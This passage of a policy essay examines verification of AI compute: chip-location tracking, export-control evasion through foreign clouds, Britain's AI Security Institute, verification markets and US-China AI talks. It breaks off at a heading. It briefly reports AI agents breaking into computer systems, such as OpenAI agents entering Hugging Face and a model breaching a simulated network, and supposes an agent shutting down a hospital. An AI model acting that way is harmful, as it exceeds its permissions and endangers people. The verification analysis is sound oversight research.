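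A Chinese company can train a model on chips in Malaysia without moving them. The chips would all pass the timing test because they would be where their owner said they were. Hoefer gives the example of a chip in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was serving an American company or belonged to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

This is already a common way to get around the controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China buys large numbers of advanced chips lawfully and also evades the controls through cloud services. In November 2026, an independent research group, UnemploymentLabs, reported strong evidence that developers had trained several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1, on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips.

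The method needed no access to a data centre. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers and divides that work between a chip's processing units, of which Hopper chips have 132 and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. This division leaves a statistical pattern in the finished weights. The researchers repeated the process on the same types of chip and found matching patterns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. They could also roughly estimate how many chips each developer had used, but they could not tell where the chips were or who owned them, so the finding is not evidence of smuggling. The method also requires a published model, and a developer that knew about it could presumably change how it generates the random numbers.

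The United States has started to restrict rented computing directly. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would limit shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. New rules on remote access, which took effect two days later, require a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that serves countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. To enforce such a rule, a cloud company must know who its customers really are, and an auditor must check its records. Timing measurements can't link a job to an approved customer, but workload attestation might one day do so.

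Chips already abroad are harder to track. Nvidia could extend location software to older models, but someone who has smuggled a chip will not install it. A register would still help with chips sold lawfully, because an auditor could ask each known owner to account for them. It would not recover chips that have already disappeared, which remain useful for years. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers are learning to do more with less powerful hardware, while the grey market is growing faster than the agencies that police it. It concludes that any single point of control will eventually fail.

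Older chips lose value as newer ones appear, so a tracking system that covered every new chip from 2027 would cover a growing share of the world's useful compute. American leverage would increase with that share, as long as American companies kept their lead over other suppliers.

### Could the same tools serve an agreement between equals?

Export tracking checks whether a chip has left the places where it is allowed to be. That is not enough to verify an agreement between State A and State B, because B's chips are supposed to be in B. State A needs to know which data centre each chip is in, and whether B has declared that data centre.

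Timing could answer this if the landmark were much closer. An uncertainty of 0.1 milliseconds corresponds to 10 kilometres, so a distant server could not distinguish two neighbouring buildings. A trusted server inside the declared site might receive a reply in 0.02 milliseconds, which would place the chip within 2 kilometres. The chip would have to respond very quickly, and A would need to secure the server against tampering. An inspector could then confirm the rest by counting racks.

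The more routine parts would also transfer, such as a unique identity for each chip, a register of owners and procedures for dealing with missing chips. Scher and Thiergart's plan to track each chip from the factory until its destruction needs all of these. Governments and companies that learn to run these systems for export control will also find out how often chips fail to reply even when their owners are following the rules, which would be hard to learn during a crisis.

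Control of the system is a bigger obstacle than precision. Nvidia runs the servers that receive Fleet Intelligence data, and the audits are American. If State A were the United States, B would rely on its rival's leading chipmaker for evidence of its own compliance, and A would learn nothing about chips that B had made itself. An agreement between equals would need landmarks run by both sides or by a third party, open software that both had examined, and the same obligations for every manufacturer. Whoever runs a landmark could make it report a false time, so B might insist that servers under different control give consistent results before anyone treats a chip as missing.

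The obligations would also have to apply to the United States. A full register of American chips would include those that serve the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and Washington may be at least as reluctant as Beijing to reveal where they are. Rough timing measurements can show that a chip is inside a country without identifying the building, but this protection is lost once the agreement requires the chip's location to match a declared site.

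The handover of American nuclear inspections to the IAEA offers some precedent for changing who runs a verification system, but the inspected countries wanted American reactors and mostly had no weapons programme to protect. China has been subject to chip controls for years, and its officials describe the pending American bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons. Engineers could quickly adapt the timing protocol for a treaty, but persuading Beijing to accept a system that Washington built to deny it chips would take much longer. If the United States wants to keep the option of using the system in a treaty, it has a reason to publish the designs now and leave out any means of disabling chips, even though a remote off switch would give it more power over current buyers.

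## Can a state without frontier AI gain influence or income by building verification tools?

American export conditions influence buyers because they want American chips. Britain has nothing comparable to sell. Milton acknowledges that the country does not train frontier models, has been unable to build large data centres and has no particular leverage in the AI supply chain. He wants it to build verification tools while hardly anyone else is.

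### Milton's case for Britain

Milton runs Amodo Design, the Sheffield company whose pilot combines network taps with recomputation. In August 2026 he urged Andy Burnham's new government to repeat what Britain had done with its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Britain set up the institute in 2023, when few governments employed anyone who could do this work. According to Milton, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. He says openly that he is "talking our own book", since Amodo would probably benefit if the government took his advice.

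He sees a similar opening in verification. He estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide work on it full time. There are fewer than a dozen projects, and fewer than three have more than five full-time staff. He puts all spending so far on technical research for international agreements at less than £15 million, and possibly as little as £5 million. A £10 million project would therefore put Britain in the lead immediately.

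Milton argues that demand for verification tools is already visible. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. He thinks verification equipment may end up in every AI data centre, which would make its suppliers very valuable. If Britain built this equipment, it would also gain a seat in negotiations, and its officials would understand the technology well enough to make good use of it.

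AISI already has staff who understand AI models, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has staff who understand how hostile states break into computers. Chip designers around Cambridge could help with hardware-enabled mechanisms. Milton suggests that AISI first review Amodo's pilot and try to disguise a training run as ordinary inference. It would then hire its own verification team, give grants to other groups, and run joint experiments with governments and AI companies. He also wants Britain to make verification a central topic at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

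The cost estimate is plausible for research. If an engineer costs £150,000 a year including overheads, £9 million would pay for 20 engineers for three years, which would more than double the size of the field by Milton's count. The remaining £1 million would buy the chips for about five servers with eight H100s each. This budget would be enough to compete with anyone now working on verification, but far too small to equip a large data centre.

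But a lead that can be bought cheaply may give little leverage, because others can buy it too. If £10 million is enough, Australia, South Korea or a single AI company could take the lead next year. Milton attributes the lack of funding to a bystander effect, in which many people want the tools but wait for somebody else to pay. People can wait when they expect to share the benefits anyway, and a tool whose benefits spread that widely is hard for its maker to withhold as leverage.

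An early start could still matter if experience is slow to acquire, but Sweden and Norway took decades to build their position in seismology. Milton's claim that Britain could have an important piece of leverage "within just a few weeks" is not credible, because that is perhaps only enough time to hire someone to lead the team.

### Who would buy the tools without a treaty?

No treaty limits frontier AI, so for now a toolmaker needs customers with other reasons to buy.

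| Possible buyer | What it wants to establish | What an independent toolmaker would compete with |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company using American chips | Where its chips are | Nvidia's software and physical audits |
| Business paying for an AI service | Which model is answering | The provider's own assurances or signed records |
| Organisation with confidential data | That the machine's owner can't read the data | Security features built into the chips |
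| AI developer under public pressure | That outsiders have checked its safety work | Evaluators working inside the company |

Export compliance is the most immediate need for verification tools, because the rules already exist. But Nvidia is requiring some cloud companies to use its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, and American auditors will rely on the results. A British company might make a tool that is harder to fool, but customers would have little reason to buy it unless Nvidia or the Commerce Department accepted it.

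Proof of which model is answering could interest many more customers. An AI provider can save money by secretly substituting a smaller model, and the customer may not notice. Amodo's pilot addresses this problem, and so does FlashProve-Next. How much a customer should pay for the proof depends on the loss it would prevent:

value of proof = annual bill × chance of substitution × share of the service's value lost.

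As an invented example, suppose a company spends £1 million a year on an AI service and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the provider will substitute a model worth half as much. Proof that the provider is running the agreed model is then worth at most £10,000 a year, or 1 per cent of the bill. A hospital or bank might pay far more, because using an unapproved model could harm patients or break the law. Even a regulator in a single country could create a market by requiring such proof.

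Customers with confidential data can already use the confidential computing built into some recent chips. A chipmaker can include such a feature in the price of a chip, while a separate supplier has to charge for it. If the built-in version gives the customer most of what it needs, the supplier can charge only for what its own product adds.

Bundling is a serious threat to an independent toolmaker because most businesses will trust the chipmaker, as they trust the makers of their other computer equipment. The customers most willing to pay extra for independent equipment are those who distrust the chipmaker or its government, so the toolmaker still depends on rival states reaching an agreement, which they have not yet done.

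AI developers have begun to accept outside scrutiny without a treaty. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators can receive source code, training data and intermediate versions of models, and METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI linked the arrangement to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

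This is good news for Apollo, part of the cluster of London organisations that Milton credits partly to AISI, but less encouraging for makers of verification equipment. Evaluators who can read the code and question the engineers have less need for a sealed device that proves the same facts without revealing anything else. The episode also suggests that political pressure can create demand quickly, so a toolmaker's sales may depend more on what governments require than on how well its product works.

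### How large could the market be?

Official British figures cover AI assurance, which is much broader than verification and includes measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It says this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* projects £6.53 billion by 2035 if growth continues at its recent rate and many of the barriers remain.

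The lower figure requires growth of about 18 per cent a year for 11 years, and the higher one about 30 per cent. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), citing the roadmap, puts the market at nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, five years earlier than the official projection.

None of these figures shows how much customers would spend on verification tools. Assurance includes companies' checks on their own systems, and the roadmap says that independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market. It also cites a November 2024 government estimate of only 161 British assurance firms, so the total seems to depend heavily on who is counted. If verification tools made up 1 per cent of Frontier Economics' projected market, they would contribute about £65 million in 2035.

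According to the roadmap, assurance firms complain that they cannot get enough information about the systems they assess, partly because clients want to protect commercial secrets. A verification tool that ran an agreed test on a model without revealing the model to the assessor might make some clients more cooperative, though they would still have to want the assessment.

The market would be much bigger if every AI data centre had a device, as Milton hopes. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier chips, enough to fill about 2.5 million servers with eight chips each. At a hypothetical price of $1,000 per server, equipping them all would cost $2.5 billion, less than 0.5% of what the chips would cost at $30,000 each. If operators replaced the equipment every five years, sales would average $500 million a year.

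The toolmaker's profit would depend on competition. If annual sales were $500 million, a sole supplier might keep half as profit, or $250 million. One of several companies selling the same open design might have a quarter of the sales and a 10 per cent margin, for a profit of $12.5 million. Either would be a success for a small company in Sheffield, but $12.5 million a year would make little difference to the British economy.

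International inspectorates alone would be a small market for verification tools. Running the nuclear test-ban organisation and the IAEA's safeguards costs roughly $300 million a year in total, and only part of that buys equipment. An AI inspectorate of similar size could support a few specialised suppliers. The larger market depends on governments requiring data-centre owners to install the equipment at their own expense.

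### Can a design be open and still make money?

A commercial customer might accept a sealed box from a reputable supplier, but States A and B would probably want an open design, as Baker and colleagues propose for network taps. An open design can still earn money if it is patented, because a patent discloses how an invention works and lets its owner charge others for using it. Britain could publish its design for a network tap, let both rivals inspect every circuit, and collect a licence fee. But A and B would hesitate to base a security agreement on a patent that a third country could use to stop production. They would probably demand a permanent licence at a fixed price before they signed, leaving Britain with some income and little leverage.

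Manufacturing raises the same issue. A and B might each build the devices for the other's data centres, in which case no other country would sell equipment. Or they might prefer a factory in a third country where both could station inspectors. The host would gain jobs and, in principle, the power to delay deliveries, but that power would give A and B a good reason to open a second factory elsewhere.

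Services may be a safer source of income than devices. Someone has to install the equipment, attack it to find weaknesses, train inspectors and investigate strange readings. Experience matters in this work, and others can't gain it from a published circuit diagram. A and B would still want their own engineers to do the most sensitive parts.

AISI already gives away one tool, Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Both hope it will become the industry standard, which would let British firms recruit people already trained on it and give AISI a continuing role in shaping the field. This is worthwhile influence over how people test models, but Britain could not cut users off by withholding Inspect, because they could keep the copies they have.

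A company with a valuable closed product may not stay under national control either. Milton cites Faculty AI, a British company that had worked with AISI, as evidence of the institute's economic benefits. Accenture, a consultancy headquartered in Ireland, bought Faculty in January 2026 for about $1 billion. The founders and investors did well, and many of the jobs may remain in Britain, but the government gained no obvious means of influencing anyone. A government that wanted leverage from a verification company would need some control over its exports or ownership, which would make foreign customers more suspicious of the product.

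### How secure is AISI's influence?

British ministers already had a theory of leverage much like Milton's. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as technology secretary, Kendall (2026) said that a country seeking true leverage must be "a keystone in the global tech architecture", and she cited AISI as an example of British strength. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos could find previously unknown security flaws, AISI tested the claim and confirmed it.

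The British government allocated AISI £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. An opinion column in Mint puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and that of its American equivalent at $10 million, so Britain spends roughly nine times as much. Ten other countries have created similar bodies, often with British help.

AISI depends on companies to share their models voluntarily, because it has no legal power to compel them. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that AISI had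 tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had examined them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said that the companies were American and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

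The timing was embarrassing for Burnham, who was in New York that week to propose that Britain act as an "honest broker" on AI, with AISI in a leading role. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the US had made the request. President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

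The United States soon reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. By December AISI had also tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

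AISI may have lost little in the 17 days between the two newspaper reports, and ministers confirmed only that it had lost access to Mythos 5.1. But even a short delay matters to an institute whose main value is early warning, because a tester who has to wait for new models will soon be preparing for threats that have already changed. In the December test, GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to break into a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure.

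Britain's supporters could reasonably call the reversal a diplomatic success, but it is hard to call it leverage because neither government has said what Britain offered, if anything. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan describing weeks of work with the American government and the companies, including talks at the United Nations and at a meeting of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland. AISI's reputation may well have helped. But the White House may just have finished its review or decided that the restriction was unnecessary.

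American developers could also turn to their own government's testers and to private evaluators such as METR, while Britain had no other source for the models. Narayan seemed to recognise this. Asked about access, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

Britain could pass a law requiring companies to submit their models before selling them in the country. Companies would then submit models to keep access to the British market, which they value, rather than out of goodwill. But if Washington forbade an American company to comply, the company could not obey both governments, and it might release its models later in Britain or not at all.

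Verification tools would be less exposed to this problem at first. British engineers can design a network tap, fit it to servers that Britain owns, and ask the NCSC to attack it without permission from Washington. This is an advantage over testing other countries' models, and probably the best part of Milton's diplomatic case. The engineers would need permission to try the tap on a very large training run, since the companies that carry out such runs are American or Chinese. Using the tap to verify an agreement would also require permission, because whoever controls the site has to allow its installation.

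### Can a middle power act as a broker?

A state might gain influence by certifying other countries' AI, even if it had no equipment to sell. Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics develops a theory of how in *Brokerage in the Black Box*. Tran expects trust to come increasingly from institutions that certify, audit and document AI systems, because outsiders can't reliably check how advanced models work and the models' owners have commercial and security reasons to keep them secret.

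Tran compares this to the regulation of medicines. Regulators can approve a drug without fully understanding how it works, because they rely on clinical trials, staged approval and monitoring after it goes on sale. If AI regulation develops the same way, the institutions that run the checks will gain authority. Tran argues that "technological swing states", which have technical ability and close ties to both the United States and China, are well placed to provide these institutions.

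| Country | Strategy | What Tran counts as influence | Where the influence seems to come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Delay commitments to either side | American waivers for Korean chip plants in China | Memory chips |
| Singapore | Work with different partners on different issues | Wide use of its AI governance framework | Data centres, undersea cables and a reputation for good regulation |
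| India | Redefine what governance is for | Development language in G20 and later AI negotiations | Its diplomatic position and the G20 presidency |

South Korea provides the clearest evidence that a middle power changed a great power's choices. In 2022, US restrictions on exports of chipmaking equipment to China threatened Samsung and SK Hynix plants there. South Korea obtained waivers that let the two companies keep bringing in American equipment without a separate licence each time. The United States had a reason to compromise because South Korea produces more than 60 per cent of the world's memory chips. That leverage came from an industry that would take many years and enormous sums to replace, so the case does not show that a country can gain similar leverage by auditing AI.

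The waivers were also insecure. In mid-2025, the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them, and Tran describes them as dependent on American officials' decisions. In this respect, South Korea's position resembled Britain's a year later, even though South Korea had far more to bargain with.

Singapore is closer to a broker whose institutions others trust. It published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and has updated it since, drawing on international standards. Industry groups have adopted the framework as a template, and Tran argues that others rely on Singapore's credibility because they cannot inspect AI systems themselves. But she gives no example of the United States or China accepting a Singaporean certificate as evidence about the other's AI. Companies may follow the framework simply because it is well written or because they do business in Singapore.

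India used its G20 presidency in 2023 to shift discussion of AI from safety and security towards development and inclusion, and similar language appeared in later negotiations. Tran concludes that India changed what other governments wanted, but governments often accept new wording without changing their policies. Many other developing countries also wanted this emphasis, so India's contribution is hard to isolate.

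The three cases illustrate how middle powers might gain influence, but not how often the approach works, because Tran did not compare them with countries that tried something similar and failed. She presents the study as an initial exploration, does not claim a fully specified causal theory, and accepts that the outcomes may not reflect deliberate strategies. She studies certification and auditing in general, so her theory would need further support before a government used it to justify investing in compute verification.

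Britain also fits the theory less well than the three examples. Tran's swing states avoid exclusive allegiance to one great power, while Britain is a close American military and intelligence ally. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI is uniquely placed to be an honest broker because it has excellent staff and neither AI superpower created it. But AISI built its reputation on models from American companies, and the White House was able to interrupt the supply. The NCSC, whose skills Milton wants to use, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. That connection would make British engineers very good at finding flaws in a monitoring device, but it would also give China good reason to worry about flaws they did not report.

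Britain could still broker agreements among countries that already trust it. It chairs the international network of AI security institutes and takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda and hopes for a global agreement. This gives Britain the same opportunity India had, even without a verification industry. Working verification equipment might make Britain's proposals more persuasive if it were ready in time.

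### Are governments paying for verification?

Britain announced a large AI package shortly before its October 2026 Budget, but none of the listed programmes is specifically for AI verification. The package includes another £120 million for AISI to spend on testing, research and technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The table compares some of the main items and earlier spending with Milton's proposal.

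| Programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting and countering biological threats |
| AISI, October 2026 | £120 million extra | Testing, research and technical standards |
| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | £60 million extra | Health and care, AI security, assurance and safe adoption |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Research on making AI act as intended |
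| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18 million | Chip-design skills |
| Centre for AI Measurement | £10.5 million | Standards and assurance tools |
| Milton's proposal | £10 million | AI verification |

AISI could set up a verification team with less than a tenth of its new money. The procurement scheme could also buy verification tools, since it covers AI security and assurance. Some verification work may already have public funding, because smaller grants might not appear in the announcement. But ministers had Milton's proposal for more than two months before they announced the package, and verification was not among the priorities they publicised.

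The assurance money is also smaller than it first appears. In 2025 the government created an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new ways of checking advanced AI systems. According to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*, the £10.5 million centre at the National Physical Laboratory is part of this fund. If the fund covers the centre's whole budget, only £0.5 million is left for everything else. The laboratory does have highly relevant skills, since national measurement institutes exist to solve problems like measuring a chip's power use or setting an acceptable error for recomputation.

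International cooperation has so far focused on subjects related to verification rather than on verification itself. In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security, with plans to develop common standards, share sensitive information, and exchange ideas on how to evaluate models, as The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports. Verification is not one of the three priorities they announced, though they could add it fairly easily. In Europe, verification receives some public support through the government-funded institute hosting Lucid Computing's trial.

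The Alignment Project is a practical model for raising more money. AISI runs it with contributions from Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. By early 2026 it was supporting about 60 research projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. A verification fund organised the same way could pay for several competing designs and give more than one government experience of testing them. Britain would have to share the credit, and no single contributor could easily withhold the results. But a suspicious government would more readily accept a device that several countries had funded and their engineers had tried to break than one that Britain had developed alone.

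## Would the United States and China accept checks on their AI?

Britain can design verification tools without anyone's permission, but the most important users would be the United States and China, because an agreement to limit frontier AI would achieve little without them. American AI companies have started to ask for such tools, and scholars in both countries are studying them. However, public accounts of talks between the two governments mention no offer by either to let the other check anything.

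### Who is asking for the tools?

Milton cites the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 as evidence of demand. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that it had 1,224 signatures a day later. The signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, warned that automated AI research might make AI improve faster than people could understand or control it. They said companies and countries might then need to slow down together but have no way to do so. They asked the US government to support work on tools for doing this, but did not ask it to slow anyone down yet.

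Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed the letter. Both companies endorsed it, but Elon Musk's xAI did not. One early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff.

The letter is weaker evidence of demand for verification than it first appears. It does not mention verification, although Fortune (2026) described its aim as partly about verifying a slowdown, and one signatory from OpenAI called separately for "credible, verifiable international coordination". Neither company's endorsement, as Zvi quotes it, promised money or access to data centres. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, which leaves the next step to the government.

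The letter is also vague about what anyone would verify. Zvi thinks this was deliberate and wise, because it let people who disagree about the danger all sign. But engineers need something more specific. Amodo gives three examples of claims its tools might check: that a data centre is running finished models and not training new ones, that a model in use has passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. It says it needs guidance from companies and governments on which claims matter most, but they have not yet given it.

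### Can Washington fund verification and extend its lead?

The Institute for Progress, the think tank whose researcher Tao Burga supports chip tracking, responded to the letter with 23 recommendations for American policy, six of them on verification. The main one is to form a consortium of government, industry and charities, co-led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart. The consortium would award grants, provide test hardware, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. The institute also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, about eight times the budget that Mint reported.

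The institute finds that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, even by an optimistic count. It argues that a reliable international agreement today would require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. With better tools, governments could restrict a few dangerous activities and leave the rest alone.

Another seven recommendations are meant to extend the American lead over China. The institute estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and is about eight months ahead in what its models can do. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the computing advantage to well over a hundred times, which the institute thinks would add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one, might add about seven more months, though that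 figure comes from the American industry, which wants protection from distillation. The institute thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, summarise the reasoning behind the institute's plan: a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations. The two aims support each other in some ways. An American company that was two years ahead could move chips from risky research to safety work without losing its position. If export controls were effective, Washington could offer to relax them in return for monitoring. A treaty's inspectors could also use the register of chips that the institute wants for export control to work out what to count.

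But a longer lead also gives the United States less reason to accept any limit, and China more reason to see a proposed limit as an attempt to hold it back. Export controls can also weaken verification if they push China to make chips that no American register covers. This may already be happening. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese companies have placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can buy under licence, while they try to build their own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

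The value of a lead in chips may also fall quickly. The Institute for Progress notes that better training methods may cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of ten or more each year. If so, a model that took State B 10,000 chips to train in 2026 would take 1,000 chips in 2027 and 100 in 2028, over the same number of days. China might then need American chips less, which would make chip controls less useful in negotiations. Undeclared training would also be much harder to find, because a smaller data centre could hide a dangerous project. The two aims are therefore compatible only if Washington is willing to bargain while it is ahead, rather than waiting until its lead is as long as possible.

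### What have the two governments agreed?

Official talks on AI had an uncertain start. China announced a new dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but the United States issued no matching statement, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out. On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the dialogue now existed. He also said the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The AI talks took place alongside trade consultations, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes, so the officials in charge were economic ministers rather than arms-control negotiators.

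President Trump and President Xi agreed on the incident channel in Washington later that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said what it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

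Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Rediff (2026) quotes a more general Chinese account, in which Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control". The pledge seems to extend a November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) had recommended building on.

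As reported, none of these arrangements includes verification. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither side had explained how the military pledge would work. Some of the commitments need more verification than others.

| Commitment | What a check would have to establish |
|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | That the other government has not hidden one |
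| Exchange testing methods | Very little, since each side can try the methods itself |
| Keep humans involved in major military actions | That a person made a real decision and could have refused |

The military pledge would be the hardest to check. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds is involved in the decision, and an inspector would need to see secret software and procedures to find out whether the officer was exercising any judgment. The governments would also have to define a "major" action. They could make the pledge easily because it required little of them and exposed nothing.

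The incident channel is more likely to create work for verification engineers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. One likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

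Suppose an American company's AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital. The United States says it was an accident, but China suspects an attack. Signed records of the agent's instructions and actions might help settle which it was. Checking those records would be much easier than verifying a limit on training, and the United States would want China to believe the evidence.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University likes the channel because it does not require the two governments to trust each other. How well it works may depend more on whether anyone answers. In 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times.

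Some forms of cooperation need no verification. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries share, to a limited extent, information about new threats and ways to test for dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to design a new pathogen or evade human control. Each country would use what it learned to make its own AI safer, and it has reason to do that regardless of what the other does. If governments are content with this kind of cooperation, they will not need to buy verification tools.

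### What are Trump and Xi objecting to?

Trump has made the leading country's case for refusing checks. After the September summit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and ruled out closer technical cooperation, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put the US lead at one to two years, longer than the Institute for Progress estimates. In Shenzhen he told Asian and Pacific leaders that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as The Daily Jagran (2026) reports.

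Those statements leave a little room for verification. A tool that reveals only whether a country has complied would not give China American technology. Trump also told the leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. A limit on training would slow American companies, but a narrow rule, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, would not. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, had urged the two presidents to issue a joint statement about pacing AI, but the reported results of the September summit do not include one.

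Even Americans who want to slow AI development may want to stay ahead of China. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown on safety grounds but also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". Anyone who holds both views will want an agreement that preserves the American lead.

China presents itself as the champion of cooperation on AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai. A year later Xi Jinping said in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He has since proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These proposals could help poorer countries to use AI and give China more say over the rules, but they do not include foreign monitoring of Chinese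 data centres.

Beijing also says it takes AI safety seriously, but it has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, according to The Straits Times. The form of a limit therefore matters a lot. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead. If both countries agreed to stop at the current American level, China could catch up in about eight months. If they agreed to halve their speed instead, China would need 16 months to reach today's American level, and the United States would still be ahead.

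China would probably prefer the first rule and the United States the second. Reliable tools could verify compliance with either, but they would not help the governments choose between them.

China has accepted foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends them to chemical plants in every member state that has declarable ones. But the convention applies the same rules to every member, and no rival controls it. Beijing would find it harder to accept tools from an American consortium whose advocates also want to extend the American lead. The wider dispute between the two countries makes acceptance harder still. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless.

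Chinese experts are more interested in technical checks than their government's public statements suggest. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University, Dong calls for AI systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. She also points to cryptographic proofs. Western engineers are developing the same techniques. But her argument is about AI safety in general, and Beijing could adopt such checks at home without letting American inspectors see the results.

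### A joint Chinese and Western paper

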